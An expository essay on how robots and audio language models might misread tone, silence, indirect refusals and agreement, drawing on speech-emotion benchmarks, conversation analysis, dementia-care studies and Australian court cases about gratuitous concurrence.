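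A listener can correctly judge that someone sounds unsure without knowing why. The same features also made voices sound dishonest, but when Goupil and colleagues told 20 listeners that the speakers might be bluffing at poker, eight took the doubtful voices as lies, seven took the confident ones as lies, and five made no clear distinction. Similarly, a user who sounds unsure about throwing out the milk may want to keep it, be trying to remember when they opened it, or be thinking about something else.

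### Whether audio language models use tone

Many audio language models started out as text models, and they may still rely mainly on the words. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with LISTEN, a benchmark of 7,939 multiple-choice questions about a speaker's emotion. In some recordings the words are neutral ("It's eleven o'clock") and only the voice carries emotion. In others, the voice matches the words or conflicts with them, as in sarcastic lines from television. A last group has no words, only sounds such as sighs and laughter. The table shows how five models did when given only the audio, and how a system would do if it always gave the most common answer.

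| Recording | Accuracy of the five models | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional voice | 16.5–34.9% | 16.9% |
| Words and voice agree | 30.7–42.4% | 26.5% |
| Words and voice conflict | 35.8–38.5% | 39.0% |
| No words | 15.7–22.7% | 32.6% |

When the words were neutral, most models did better than the fixed answer, so they clearly got some information from the voice. But they still tended to answer "neutral". Adding the transcript raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 34.9% to 41.7%, but lowered that of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni from 34.0% to 19.8%. The recording already contained everything in the transcript, so the transcript probably just drew more attention to the neutral words.

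When words and voice conflicted, the models mostly labelled the emotion "ridicule" or "frustration", whatever it actually was. They scored poorly as a result, but these labels might be good enough for a robot. If "great, throw it all away" sounds sarcastic, the robot should ask before emptying the fridge, whether the speaker is disgusted or angry.

Those models are from 2025. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026), the main system was OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5, and the researchers measured the mismatch that occurs naturally in speech instead of selecting sarcasm. They gave the words and the voice of each utterance separate positions on three scales: valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (powerless to in control). The mismatch is based on the distance between the two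 positions,

d = ‖v(words) − v(voice)‖

which a statistical model then converts into a probability that the utterance belongs to a high-mismatch group. This score agreed fairly well with human judgements, with a correlation of 0.65.

Greater mismatch made errors more likely in all three collections of recordings. Each one-standard-deviation increase in mismatch multiplied the odds of an error by 1.25 for actors reading emotional sentences, 1.15 for dialogue from the television series *Friends*, and 1.20 for unscripted opinion videos. These effects are modest, since multiplying the odds by 1.15 would raise a 40% error rate to about 43%. For the videos, the effect was about as large when the model had only the transcript, so some of those utterances may simply have been harder to interpret. Two other families of models showed no reliable effect on the *Friends* dialogue or the videos.

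A more worrying result is that hearing the *Friends* lines did not help the OpenAI model identify the emotion in them. With a simple prompt, its accuracy was 59.7% from the transcript alone and 58.0% when it also had the recording. With a longer prompt that included instructions for resolving conflicts between words and voice, accuracy was 60.6% from the transcript and 54.0% with the recording. For the actors' emotional sentences, adding the recording raised accuracy with the same prompt from 81.4% to 90.7%. The model seems able to use an obviously emotional voice, but it seems to gain little or nothing from the way people speak in a scripted conversation, which is probably closer to how they speak to a robot in the kitchen.

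Jing and Laban describe work by Billa, who gave audio language models words and voices that contradicted each other. The models followed the text far more often than the voice, even when instructed to trust the voice. A robot maker therefore can't assume that adding "pay attention to how the user sounds" to the system prompt will have much effect.

A model that receives sound has some advantage over one that gets only a transcript. In *Benchmarking Contextual and Paralinguistic Reasoning in Speech-LLMs*, Wang, Sailor and colleagues (2025) asked questions meant to require both the words and the way the speaker said them, such as why a speaker was happy. On clips of 30 to 60 seconds, GPT-4o scored 67 out of 100 with audio, while the better of two transcript-based systems scored 56. But Qwen2-Audio, which processed the sound 30 seconds at a time, scored only 51. The transcript-based systems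 also did well enough to suggest that many of the questions could be answered from the words alone, so even a benchmark designed to require tone can overestimate how well a model uses it.

*SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated spoken replies instead of emotion labels. In its simulated everyday conversations, 43.3% of the errors came from misinterpreting vocal cues. Another AI model compared pairs of replies and gave each system a score out of 100, with 50 for a draw. In Chinese, Google's Gemini Audio scored only 23 against Doubao, a Chinese voice model. In English, Doubao scored 46 against Gemini. The scores also reflect how natural and appropriate the replies were, not just how well the systems interpreted tone, but the difference between languages is a reason to test a robot in every language its users speak.

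### From one language to another

Only a few languages have large collections of speech with emotion labels, so developers will often have to adapt a model trained on English. Halmai and Gosztolya (2026), in *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, measured how well this works. They trained a speech model on about 100 hours of English podcasts, then adapted it with 1 to 20 hours of Taiwanese Mandarin. They compared its estimates of arousal, valence and dominance with human ratings, and with the results of a model trained on 100 hours of Mandarin.

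With two hours of Mandarin, the English model matched the one trained on 100 hours of Mandarin at predicting arousal. Valence required about 20 hours, and even then the correlation with human ratings was only 0.36, compared with about 0.6 for arousal. The model trained on 100 hours did no better on valence, so transfer doesn't fully explain the weakness. Halmai and Gosztolya suspect it is partly because the underlying speech model was pretrained mostly on English.

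A robot may therefore detect that a Mandarin speaker is worked up well before it can tell whether they are delighted or upset. If someone cries out as the robot lifts a vase, arousal alone might be enough reason to pause, but it won't show whether they want the robot to continue. The study covers two languages and only the emotional function of prosody. Transferring the other two functions could be harder, because an offer with falling pitch follows a local convention that ratings of arousal or valence would not capture.

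### "Yes, fine"

Suppose a robot asks whether it should shred some old letters, and the owner replies "yes, fine" slowly, quietly and with falling pitch. A system that uses only the transcript has a direct question and an affirmative answer, so it shreds the letters. If the owner complains later, the log will contain a clear "yes" and no record of what went wrong.

An audio-based system could notice the delivery but might still misinterpret it. If it sorts voices by emotion, it may label this one "neutral" or "sad", and neither label is enough to decide what to do with the letters. If it looks for doubt, the cues conflict. In Goupil and colleagues' experiments, slow and quiet speech sounded doubtful, but falling pitch sounded certain. The owner may be reluctant, or may have decided but be tired, ill, or sad to part with the letters. Knowing how this owner normally says yes would help.

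As an invented example, suppose that one in ten of the owner's yeses is reluctant, and that slow, quiet speech is three times as common in reluctant yeses as in willing ones. If the robot hears a slow, quiet yes, the odds of reluctance rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. If it also hears falling pitch, which is half as common in reluctant yeses, and the cues are independent, the odds drop to 1.5:9, or about 14%. The robot should still believe that the owner probably means yes. But a one-in-seven chance of shredding letters that someone wanted to keep is a good reason to ask again, though the same chance might be acceptable for moving them to another shelf.

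## How people refuse without saying no

Asking again only helps if the robot can interpret the second answer. Suppose a care robot asks a woman whether it should wash her hair now. She pauses for half a second, breathes in, and answers, "Well, that's kind of you, but my neighbour's coming at eleven." Most English speakers would take this as a refusal, although she never says "no".

### Preference

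Conversation analysts explain answers like hers with the concept of preference. Accepting an offer, request or invitation is the "preferred" reply, and tends to be immediate and plain ("I'd love to"). Refusing is "dispreferred", and tends to come late, softened and with a reason. The terms describe how people reply, not what they want, so someone can give a preferred reply to an invitation they dread.

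*Just Say No?* (Kitzinger and Frith, 1999) summarises this research and lists four common features of refusals: delays, prefaces such as "well", palliatives (remarks that soften the blow), and accounts (explanations or excuses). The woman's answer has all four. The half-second of silence is the delay, and her breath extends it. A human helper might already expect a refusal and try to improve the offer ("it won't take long"). "Well" is the preface, a sign that the answer won't be a simple yes. "That's kind of you" is the palliative. The neighbour's visit is the account, which presents her as unable rather than unwilling, so nobody is to blame. If the robot replies that it can finish by half past ten, it is treating her refusal as a scheduling problem.

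Analysts identify refusals by how the other speaker reacts, and don't claim to know what anyone privately wanted. In one recording that Kitzinger and Frith cite, a caller asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears two seconds of silence, and then says "Probably not". This is good evidence of how the caller understood the silence, but not of whether the caller was right. A robot about to wash someone's hair needs to interpret that person's response correctly.

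### What young women and men understand

Kitzinger and Frith criticised date-rape prevention programmes that taught young women to "just say no". They held focus groups with 58 female school and university students, who said that a plain "no" to sex would feel rude, arrogant or foolish. The women preferred to say that they weren't ready yet, to add a compliment, or to claim a headache or a period. Kitzinger and Frith give no percentages because many of the women said at one point in a discussion that refusing was easy and at another that it was difficult.

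They argue that these women refuse sex in the way people ordinarily refuse anything, so a man who says he didn't understand is claiming not to know a convention he uses himself. But their evidence about how listeners understand refusals came from conversations unrelated to sex, and they had not interviewed any men. O'Byrne, Rapley and Hansen (2006), in *'You couldn't say "No", Could you?'*, held two focus groups with young men, who could recognise refusals that didn't contain the word "no", including very subtle non-verbal ones. What men say in a discussion may differ from what they do, but the result makes misunderstanding a less plausible excuse.

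A robot might not understand an indirect refusal. If it stops only when it detects "no" or "stop", it will carry on through many ordinary refusals, so its designers should not treat the absence of "no" as evidence of willingness. They should also be careful about how it handles the reasons people give for refusing. An assistant trained to solve problems may respond to "I've got a headache" by fetching painkillers and asking again, which puts pressure on someone who has already refused.

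### How much a delay reveals

Delay is the easiest of the four features for a machine to measure, but many refusals aren't late. In *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, Kendrick and Torreira (2015) timed 195 replies to requests, offers, invitations and similar proposals in recorded telephone calls. The most common response time was about the same for refusals and acceptances. The proportion of refusals exceeded that of acceptances only after a gap of about 700 milliseconds. A qualified reply was more likely after a gap longer than about 300 milliseconds, but it could be a hesitant yes as well as a softened no. For a robot, half a second of silence is therefore some evidence of a reservation, but little evidence of a refusal.

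The result also depends on what counts as the start of a reply. In one call, the reply to an invitation began after 151 milliseconds if breaths and opening particles count, and after 767 milliseconds if the reply starts with the first full clause. These figures fall on opposite sides of the 700-millisecond mark, so speech software that discards breaths and fillers could make a prompt reply look late.

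Human listeners treat a late yes as less willing. *How Long is Too Long?* (Kohtz and Niebuhr, 2017) found this with 28 German listeners, especially for pauses above 600 milliseconds. The listeners' judgements also depended on how fast the speakers talked and on whether the pause contained silence, breathing or café noise.

### Refusing care in hospital

A care robot's closest human counterpart may be a nurse trying to wash, feed or examine someone with dementia. *When people living with dementia say 'no'* (O'Brien, Beeke and colleagues, 2020) analysed 41 video recordings from wards for older people in one British hospital. Staff made more than 600 requests, and patients refused something in 28 of the recordings. Patients in general seldom refuse health professionals outright, but O'Brien and colleagues suggest that dementia makes direct refusals more likely because it impairs communication.

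In nine recordings, patients refused in words without softening, usually by saying "no". In six others, they refused only with their bodies, for example by closing their mouth as a spoon approached or pulling their hand away from a needle. In fourteen recordings, patients softened their refusals by saying that they couldn't do something, didn't want to, or saw no need for it. One patient saw no reason for a nurse to look at her arm because she didn't believe it was broken.

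O'Brien and colleagues left out cases where patients didn't respond at all, because neither the staff nor the researchers could tell whether the patient was refusing, hadn't understood, or was unable to respond. The researchers included experienced clinicians and could replay the video, so a bedside robot that sees the moment only once probably won't do better.

The wording of the request also seemed to matter. Patients often refused after tentative questions such as "Is it okay if I have a listen to your chest?" Other times, staff announced what they were about to do before checking, as in "I'm just gonna give your mouth a little wipe", then "is that okay?" Patients agreed every time staff did this. One man had turned down a shave earlier that morning, but said "yeah" when another nurse told him they were going to have a quick shave. O'Brien and colleagues think confident wording conveys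 that the task is important and that the speaker is an expert. However, the wording wasn't randomly assigned, and staff may have made announcements mainly to patients who were already cooperating.

A robot could use the same wording to get more yeses, but each yes would probably be worse evidence of willingness. What matters is the ratio

P(yes | willing) ÷ P(yes | unwilling)

Suppose that 90% of willing patients and 20% of unwilling ones say yes to an open question. A yes then multiplies the odds that the patient is willing by 4.5. If 95% of willing patients and 80% of unwilling ones say yes to an announcement, a yes multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. A robot that treats this answer as permission lacks two safeguards that a nurse making the same announcement may have. The nurse can still watch the patient's face and stop, and may be acting on a formal decision that the care is in the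 patient's best interests.

Refusals of this kind are common. *Rejection of Care in Hospitalized Persons Living With Dementia* (Shaw, Ward and colleagues, 2021) reports that patients rejected care in 48.9% of 88 care encounters observed in a hospital in the American Midwest. Nearly all the encounters included some "elderspeak", a kind of baby talk that research in nursing homes has linked to refusals. This link is a reason to be wary of giving a care robot a sweet, childish voice.

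Many patients who resist care may be objecting to how it is given. NIHR Evidence, a British service that summarises health research, describes hospital fieldwork which found that resistance was usually a reaction to how staff delivered care, not a feature of dementia itself. A patient who pushes away a flannel might accept it if it were warmer, or if the robot moved more slowly. The robot still has to stop before it tries to find out what was wrong.

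In *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals*, Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 care assistants and 20 family carers who helped people with advanced dementia with tasks such as washing and dressing. Knowing the person was central to how these carers dealt with refusals. A newly delivered robot doesn't have this knowledge, and there is little published research to replace it. *Iatrogenesis in the Context of Residential Dementia Care*, a review of the harm that care itself can cause, reports that the evidence on how residents express refusal is mainly anecdotal.

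### Response times in different languages

Most research on preference is based on English. To find out whether timing works similarly elsewhere, Tanya Stivers and colleagues compared ten languages in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009). They filmed informal conversations in places including Denmark, Japan, Laos, Namibia and Papua New Guinea, and measured how long people took to answer yes-or-no questions.

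*Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* reviews a study of ten languages in which the average gap between a question and its answer was 208 milliseconds. Japanese speakers were the fastest, at about 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers the slowest, at about 469. Speakers of all ten languages tended to avoid both long gaps and talking over each other. Answers that confirmed what the question suggested came faster than ones that didn't, and people answered sooner when they used a visible signal such as a nod or when the questioner was looking at them. Yong (2016), in *How Turn-Taking and Short Gaps in Conversation Are Universal*, contrasts these small differences with anecdotes about minute-long pauses in Scandinavian conversation, which the researchers did not observe.

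A difference of less than half a second is large enough to affect how a robot interprets a delay. A reply after 600 milliseconds is only about 130 milliseconds later than the Danish average, but nearly 600 later than the Japanese one. Listeners' expectations also seem to differ. Roberts, Margutti and Takano (2011), in *Judgments concerning the valence of inter-turn silence*, played phone conversations with gaps of 0, 600 or 1,200 milliseconds to speakers of American English, Italian and Japanese. All three groups rated agreement or willingness lower when the gap was longer, but their average ratings differed. Longer gaps may therefore suggest reluctance in many cultures, even if the size of the effect varies.

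### Comfortable silences in Aboriginal Australia

Ethnographers have long reported that Aboriginal Australians tolerate longer silences in conversation than other Australians. Gardner and Mushin (2015), in *Expanded transition spaces*, examined this in conversations among five elderly women who spoke Garrwa, an Aboriginal language, mixed with Kriol and Aboriginal English. When one woman asked another a question, the answer regularly took up to 1.5 seconds without any sign of trouble. The average gap for 62 questions was 0.75 seconds, about 50% longer than the longest average in the ten-language study. When nobody in particular was due to speak, the silence could last several seconds.

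Part of an answer may be visible during such a silence. In one case, a woman asked where exactly they could find wild honey. Her friend slowly turned her head to the west for 1.7 seconds, then nodded in that direction as she began to speak. A robot that used only its microphone would have recorded silence and missed the start of the answer.

Gardner and Mushin are not confident that culture explains these gaps. The women followed the same basic rules for taking turns as English speakers, and could reply instantly when they wanted to. They had known each other for many years and were sitting on a porch with little to do. White Australian couples sometimes spoke just as slowly at home in the evening, and one partner let 4.3 seconds pass after a question, perhaps because he or she was reading the newspaper. Claims about a distinct Aboriginal style of conversation may be overstated, because most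 recordings of faster talk come from phone calls, dinner parties and lively groups.

Misunderstanding silence can matter a great deal, even if the setting explains much of the silence. *Understanding Aboriginal silence in legal contexts* (Eades, 2007) examines how differences in communication affect speakers of Aboriginal English when lawyers interview or cross-examine them. Lawyers may not notice these differences because their dialect is similar to the speakers'. A robot could likewise recognise every word an Aboriginal user says and still misjudge their silences.

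### A fixed silence threshold

Suppose a robot treats one second of silence as a refusal. It offers tea to a Garrwa speaker who would have said yes after 1.4 seconds, and takes the tea away before she answers. If it rewords the offer instead ("Or shall I leave it?"), she says yes just after the second question, and the robot can't tell which question she is answering.

Treating silence as consent is more dangerous than treating it as refusal. If a robot announces that it will shred some letters unless it hears an objection within a second, it will start shredding before a slower person has refused. A longer limit reduces this risk, but if the robot also uses the limit to detect reluctance, it will miss more of the reluctance of people who usually answer quickly. Someone who normally replies almost at once might hesitate for 0.8 seconds before a quiet "all right", and even with a one-second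 limit the robot would count that as a prompt yes.

A separate pause threshold for each language wouldn't solve the problem, because the Australian couples' pauses varied with what they were doing, and people may also need more time in a second language. According to *A Cross-Cultural Approach to Cognitive State Attribution based on Inter-turn Speech Pauses*, Matzinger and colleagues found that listeners judging how willing someone was to grant a request were more tolerant of long pauses from non-native speakers. A robot with a fixed threshold would judge a migrant's delayed yes more harshly than a human listener does.

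When a person stays silent, it is more useful for the robot to leave the letters where they are and watch for a nod, a turn of the head or a hand moving away. Waiting delays the task by a few seconds, which matters only if the task is urgent.

### When a first refusal may be a ritual

A robot may miss a refusal, but in Iran it may also take a polite one too literally. *Taarof* is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often decline things they want and offer things they don't expect others to accept. An employee whose boss offers coffee should at first say no, and a passenger whose taxi driver says "Be my guest this time" should insist on paying.

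*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models know these conventions. Its benchmark, TaarofBench, has 450 role-play scenarios, each with a setting, two roles, some background and an opening line. The model replies in one of the roles, and GPT-4 judges whether the reply meets the expectation the researchers recorded. In a check of 50 replies, GPT-4's judgements matched human ones 94% of the time. Taarof is expected in 70% of the scenarios and out of place in the rest. In one of the latter, a chief executive should not decline a traditional tea that an employee has brought to a meeting, because refusing could seem disrespectful.

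| Who replied | Accuracy where taarof is expected | Accuracy where it is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

Where taarof was expected, the models scored 40 to 48 percentage points below native speakers, and at best about as well as people with no Iranian background. Each human group had only 11 people, who each answered 30 scenarios. The native speakers disagreed with the answer key nearly one time in five, so a robot that always matched the key would still sometimes be wrong about a particular Iranian.

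The models did much better in Persian. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o gained 33.1 points. But removing the mention of Iran from the English prompts made little difference to the larger models, which suggests they made little use of it. An Iranian in Canada who speaks English to a robot might therefore get the worse performance, even if it has been told where they come from. A standard classifier rated 84.5% of one model's replies as polite, but only 41.7% met the expectations for taarof. These models date from 2024, so current ones may do better. Further training on taarof also improved the one model the researchers adapted.

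TaarofBench mostly tests whether a model can behave like a polite Iranian. A home robot must instead work out whether a user who says "no, thank you" wants it to offer again. It isn't clear how often Iranians would use taarof with a machine, since a robot has no generosity to test and loses nothing by giving them tea.

If users do practice ritual refusal, the robot can repeat an offer without acting on it. Suppose it offers tea and the user declines. It could ask once more, or put the pot within reach and say that there is plenty. A user who declined out of ritual can then accept, and one who meant it has lost little more than a moment. The robot should not assume the refusal was insincere and pour the tea anyway.

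If a robot offers to wash someone and takes a ritual refusal literally, the person misses a wash and may find the robot cold. But if it mistakes a real refusal for a ritual one, it touches them against their will. A first "no" should therefore stop anything that involves the person's body, and the robot should ask again only after some time has passed or something has changed. Although a second offer is polite in some homes, repeated offers could wear someone down in any home. Even one repeated offer can put pressure on people who find it hard to refuse, like many of the women in Kitzinger and Frith's focus groups.

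### Replies with no words at all

In *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning*, Eo and Lim (2026) tested how well language models interpret nonverbal replies. All the replies were written as text, with three dots for silence, emojis for facial expressions, and bracketed descriptions for movements, such as pointing to a broken laptop. The models had to choose the best of five interpretations.

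On average, the models were right 45% of the time for silence, 51% for facial expressions and 67% for movements. People scored about 91% for silence and 93% for movements. Most of the models did far better when the indirect reply was in words. For example, if someone asks for help moving house and the other person says "Oh, my legs hurt", most models recognised the refusal. The models tested, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are no longer current.

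The answer key is a bigger problem than the age of the models. In one question, someone asks for help with moving at the weekend and the other person stays silent. The correct answer is that the silence is a deliberate refusal. A model gets no credit for choosing "A is asking a question, and B is not responding to it", although this is true. Such abstract descriptions made up more than half of the errors, and clear misinterpretations only about 11% to 23%. The low scores are therefore partly due to models choosing descriptions that leave out intention. O'Brien and colleagues also didn't infer an intention when patients didn't respond, even though they had video.

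The benchmark scores silence after a request as refusal, which treats one community's convention as the correct answer. The prompt tells models to assume that both people are taking part in good faith, which makes a deliberate silence more likely, but the three dots that represent the silence don't show how long it lasts. If it lasts a second and a half between two Garrwa speakers, the next word could easily be "yes". Eo and Lim acknowledge that they tested only English and relied on inferences that people generally assume to hold across cultures. Their six human participants came from American, Korean, Vietnamese and Bangladeshi backgrounds and mostly agreed with one another, but all were undergraduates who spoke English well.

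Giving the larger models a few worked examples raised their scores, but examples based on the same key would also teach them its convention. If a robot holding a razor counted silence as a refusal, the error would usually be harmless, because it shouldn't shave someone who hasn't answered anyway. But if it were holding a glass of water for a patient who is slow to respond, the same error could leave them thirsty.

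## When agreement is not consent

A care robot offers to wash a man's face. He says "yes", and the robot brings up a warm cloth. His "yes" is consent only if he understands what the robot is about to do, is free to say no, means to permit this particular act, and can change his mind at any point.

Agreement, compliance, acquiescence and not resisting all look much like consent. Agreement is saying yes to a question or statement, even one the person has misunderstood. Compliance is doing what someone asks, such as lifting one's chin for a washcloth, and people often comply with things they dislike. Acquiescence is letting something go ahead without objecting. Not resisting requires even less, because a person might be asleep, frightened or unable to move.

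If the robot washes him on the strength of his answer, it relies on four steps:

1. The man nodded or said yes.
2. The nod or the word signals agreement.
3. Agreeing to the question amounts to consenting to the act.
4. The consent lasts until the act ends.

Some of the best evidence of where this reasoning fails comes from Australian courts, which have had to decide from recordings whether a "yes" meant anything.

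### "Is that a clear yes?"

In March 2015, an insurance salesman telephoned David Mirrawana, an Aboriginal man, and signed him up for a policy. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Select AFSL Pty Ltd (No 2)* (2022) reproduces the end of the call. The salesman asked whether Mirrawana was happy and had understood everything, and Mirrawana replied, "Sorry?" When the salesman asked again a little later, Mirrawana said, "No worries." The salesman asked if that was a clear yes. Mirrawana said, "All clear," and added that he had "got all the key".

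The linguist Diana Eades, who gave expert evidence, thought Mirrawana had probably not understood the question and was echoing part of it to keep the conversation going. Speech recognition software could transcribe "all clear" perfectly, and a language model would still very likely misclassify it as a yes, although he had not given an affirmative answer.

Written records can hide such problems by leaving out silences and gestures. In the District Court of Queensland's *R v Casey* (2014), the judge noted that the transcript of a police interview left out the substantial silences before some of the suspect's answers. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *On Common Difficulties Facing Aboriginal Witnesses* (2012), a submission first made to a court in 2007, warns that people in a courtroom may not notice a quick movement of the hand, eyes or head. It recommends describing gestures aloud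 for the record, for example "the witness has nodded in agreement", but "in agreement" is already an interpretation. A robot's log should record the nod and the question that came before it, and keep any conclusion about agreement separate.

### Gratuitous concurrence

Even a clear yes may not signal agreement. Sociolinguists use the term "gratuitous concurrence" for answering a question with "yes", "mm" or a nod regardless of whether one agrees with it or even understands it. If the question is negative, the answer may be "no" or a shake of the head. Eades has studied the pattern mainly among Aboriginal people who speak varieties of English, and notes in *Judicial understandings of Aboriginality and language use* (2016) that observers have documented it in interviews since the mid-1800s.

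Her evidence in the Select case explains how the misunderstanding develops. The person answering may say yes to show politeness, cooperation or submission, or may agree only for the time being. A questioner used to Anglo-Australian conversation hears an unqualified yes as a definite commitment and continues on that basis. Neither notices that they have understood the exchange differently. If the person later says something that conflicts with the yes, the questioner thinks they have contradicted themselves. A robot could make the same mistake by treating a later objection as a speech recognition error because the person has "already agreed".

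Unequal power makes agreement without consent more likely. In *R v Anunga*, a 1976 case that led to guidelines for police interviews, the judge observed that many Aboriginal people gave white questioners the answers they thought were wanted, and did the same with authority figures such as police officers. These observations come from courts and police stations, so they don't show how often the same people would answer this way among friends. It is also unclear how much authority people attribute to a robot. Someone may feel no need to please a machine, but a robot that belongs to a care home and controls when residents eat or wash has some of the institution's power.

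### A yes to the police caution

In August 2012, detectives flew to Kiwirrkurra, a remote desert community, to question Gene Gibson about a death in Broome two years earlier. Gibson spoke Pintupi and spoke only conversational English. According to the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Achieving justice by overcoming language barriers*, police told him he had the right to remain silent and asked if he understood. He said "Yes", and the interview continued.

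In 2014 a judge excluded the interviews from Gibson's trial, in a ruling that Western Australia's Corruption and Crime Commission quotes at length. The judge found that Gibson had not understood the caution and had no qualified interpreter. An older relative, whom he had not wanted there, translated and pressed him to answer, and Gibson probably felt obliged to obey. The detectives continued interviewing him after his lawyer told them he didn't want to answer more questions. The judge saw a significant possibility that Gibson had misunderstood the questions, could not express himself in English, or "gave false answers in order to appear agreeable".

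Gibson nevertheless pleaded guilty to manslaughter. *Miscarriage of Justice in Western Australia* (Tulich, Blagg and Hill-De Monchaux, 2017) recounts that the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2017, when he had spent nearly five years in prison. The court found that he had probably not adequately understood the case against him, the legal advice or the consequences of his plea. It accepted that he tended towards gratuitous concurrence, but thought his severe cognitive impairments explained much of his readiness to agree. The case therefore can't isolate the effect of culture. His yes was poor evidence of understanding whatever the cause, and a robot often couldn't tell which cause applied either.

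Repeating the questions did not make the answers more reliable. Another witness in the investigation kept saying he knew nothing, then gave the detectives a detailed account, then told them he had made it up. "So I had to go with your words," he explained. A robot that rewords a request until it hears a yes may get an equally unreliable yes.

In June 2026, Ngaarda Media's *Extremely frustrating* reported a coroner's finding that the wrongful conviction might not have happened if police had accepted offers of an interpreter. The head of the interpreting service said that police had used it in only seven cases so far that year. Giving a robot the option to call a person for help will do equally little if the robot overestimates how well it understands the user and so doesn't call.

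### Testing whether someone has understood

"Do you understand?" is a weak test, because people can answer it with the same automatic yes. In the Casey case, a constable in Normanton, Queensland, read an Aboriginal woman the caution and asked if she understood. She said yes. When he asked what it meant to her, she replied, "I gotta make a statement", which is the opposite of what he had told her.

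The constable explained the caution again and got another yes, but the judge still had no confidence that the suspect understood. One of the officers had described her as "very compliant", apparently as a sign that the interview was going well. The officers had read quickly from a form without looking at her, and she looked blank. Later, when the questions were simple and concerned the previous night, she became animated and spoke readily. This contrast suggests that if a user who normally talks freely gives only short, flat yeses to requests for permission, a robot should give those yeses less weight.

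The guidelines that followed *Anunga* tell police to explain the caution simply and then ask the suspect to say what it means, phrase by phrase. A robot that proposes to wash and trim someone's hair could similarly ask what they expect it to do. If they mention only the washing, it has no consent to use the scissors. This method requires a good deal of speech and memory, and a person with dementia might fail the test even for something they clearly want.

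Gratuitous concurrence doesn't explain every misunderstanding of this kind. In *Manning v Wunungmurra* (2026), a case in the Local Court of the Northern Territory, an officer told a Yolngu woman that she didn't have to talk to police, and she said she understood. When he asked whether she had to answer his questions, she again said yes. The judge saw no sign that she generally gave gratuitous answers, since she had denied some things and asked about others. The judge also thought her English was good enough to follow that caution, but excluded earlier admissions, partly because police should have cautioned her sooner and hadn't asked her to repeat the caution back. Evidence that someone can say no therefore doesn't show that they understood a particular request.

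### From the question to the act

A person can understand a question and sincerely agree to it without consenting to what follows. The salesman had asked Mirrawana about "everything" they had discussed, and the company's sales calls lasted 20 to 35 minutes on average. Even a sincere yes would not have shown which parts he accepted. A robot creates the same problem if it asks "Shall I help you get ready?" and treats a yes as permission to undress someone.

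The Select case also shows how a questioner can produce agreement. It concerned 14 customers, 10 of them Indigenous. Agents talked fast, asked leading questions and left little time to think, and the company rewarded top sellers with prizes such as a scooter and a cruise. Eades concluded that seven customers had used gratuitous concurrence to varying degrees, though for one of them she found only a single example. According to ASIC (2022), Australia's financial regulator, the court found that the companies had coerced four customers, partly by ignoring their objections and requests for time. The companies and their director later received penalties totalling $13.6 million (ASIC, 2023).

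The companies pointed out that the regulator had not claimed that the agents knew about gratuitous concurrence. The court held that in some calls any reasonable person would have realised that the customer didn't understand, even without knowing the term. If courts took a similar view of robots, a manufacturer could not defend itself by saying that its engineers had never heard of gratuitous concurrence.

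The Human Rights Commission's submission gives courts detailed advice about how to question witnesses. It warns against these forms in particular:

| Form of question | How a robot might ask it | Why the answer is hard to use |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | "You'd like your wash now, wouldn't you?" | It invites a yes |
| Either/or | "Shall I wash your hair or leave it?" | "Yes" could refer to either option |
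| Negative | "Don't you want the blanket?" | Some varieties of Aboriginal English reverse the usual yes and no |
| Several points at once | "Shall I wash your hair, trim it and throw out this comb?" | The person may accept only one of them |
| Hypothetical | "If I washed your hair, would you want it cut?" | The person may not be agreeing to anything yet |

A judge in a land rights case complained that lawyers often asked witnesses either/or questions, such as whether they had gone out or stayed at home, and got the answer "Uwa", meaning yes. The judge's solution was to ask about one option at a time. The submission also recommends letting witnesses tell their story in their own way, with few interruptions. A robot could similarly ask "What would you like to do this morning?" before it proposes a wash. However, open questions don't help people who can only nod or blink, and the submission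 says that many Aboriginal people consider direct questions rude in any form. It acknowledges that it draws largely on general literature and that members of a particular community may have better suggestions.

### Who tends to say yes

Select's lawyers objected that it was stereotyping to treat Aboriginal customers as likely to agree without meaning it. The court disagreed, because the regulator's case rested on what each customer had said in recorded calls and on unchallenged evidence about their circumstances. Select had also instructed agents in its training manual to take extra care with Indigenous customers.

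The objection has more force against a robot that discounts every yes from a speaker with an accent. Eades emphasises that some Aboriginal people, including political leaders, judges, teachers and film-makers, are bicultural, meaning that they can switch between Aboriginal and mainstream ways of using English. It isn't clear how common this is. The Human Rights Commission quotes her as writing in 1992 that the number of truly bicultural speakers was "very small", and her 2016 article gives no estimate. She writes in that article that the ability depends mainly on how much of their life a person has spent in groups that use English in mainstream ways.

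It is difficult to judge from outside whether someone is prone to gratuitous concurrence, which means saying yes to a question regardless of whether one agrees with it or understands it. In a 2004 appeal in Western Australia, judges considered a young Aboriginal witness who lived in a Perth suburb, had attended high school there and spoke no Aboriginal language. Two of the three judges saw no reason to think that gratuitous concurrence applied to him, noting that he had disagreed with some of the lawyers' suggestions. Eades replies that the court should also have asked about his social life, since someone can grow up in a city mostly among Aboriginal relatives and friends. The jury directions she helped write use "many", "often" and "may" throughout, so that jurors don't automatically apply them to every Aboriginal witness.

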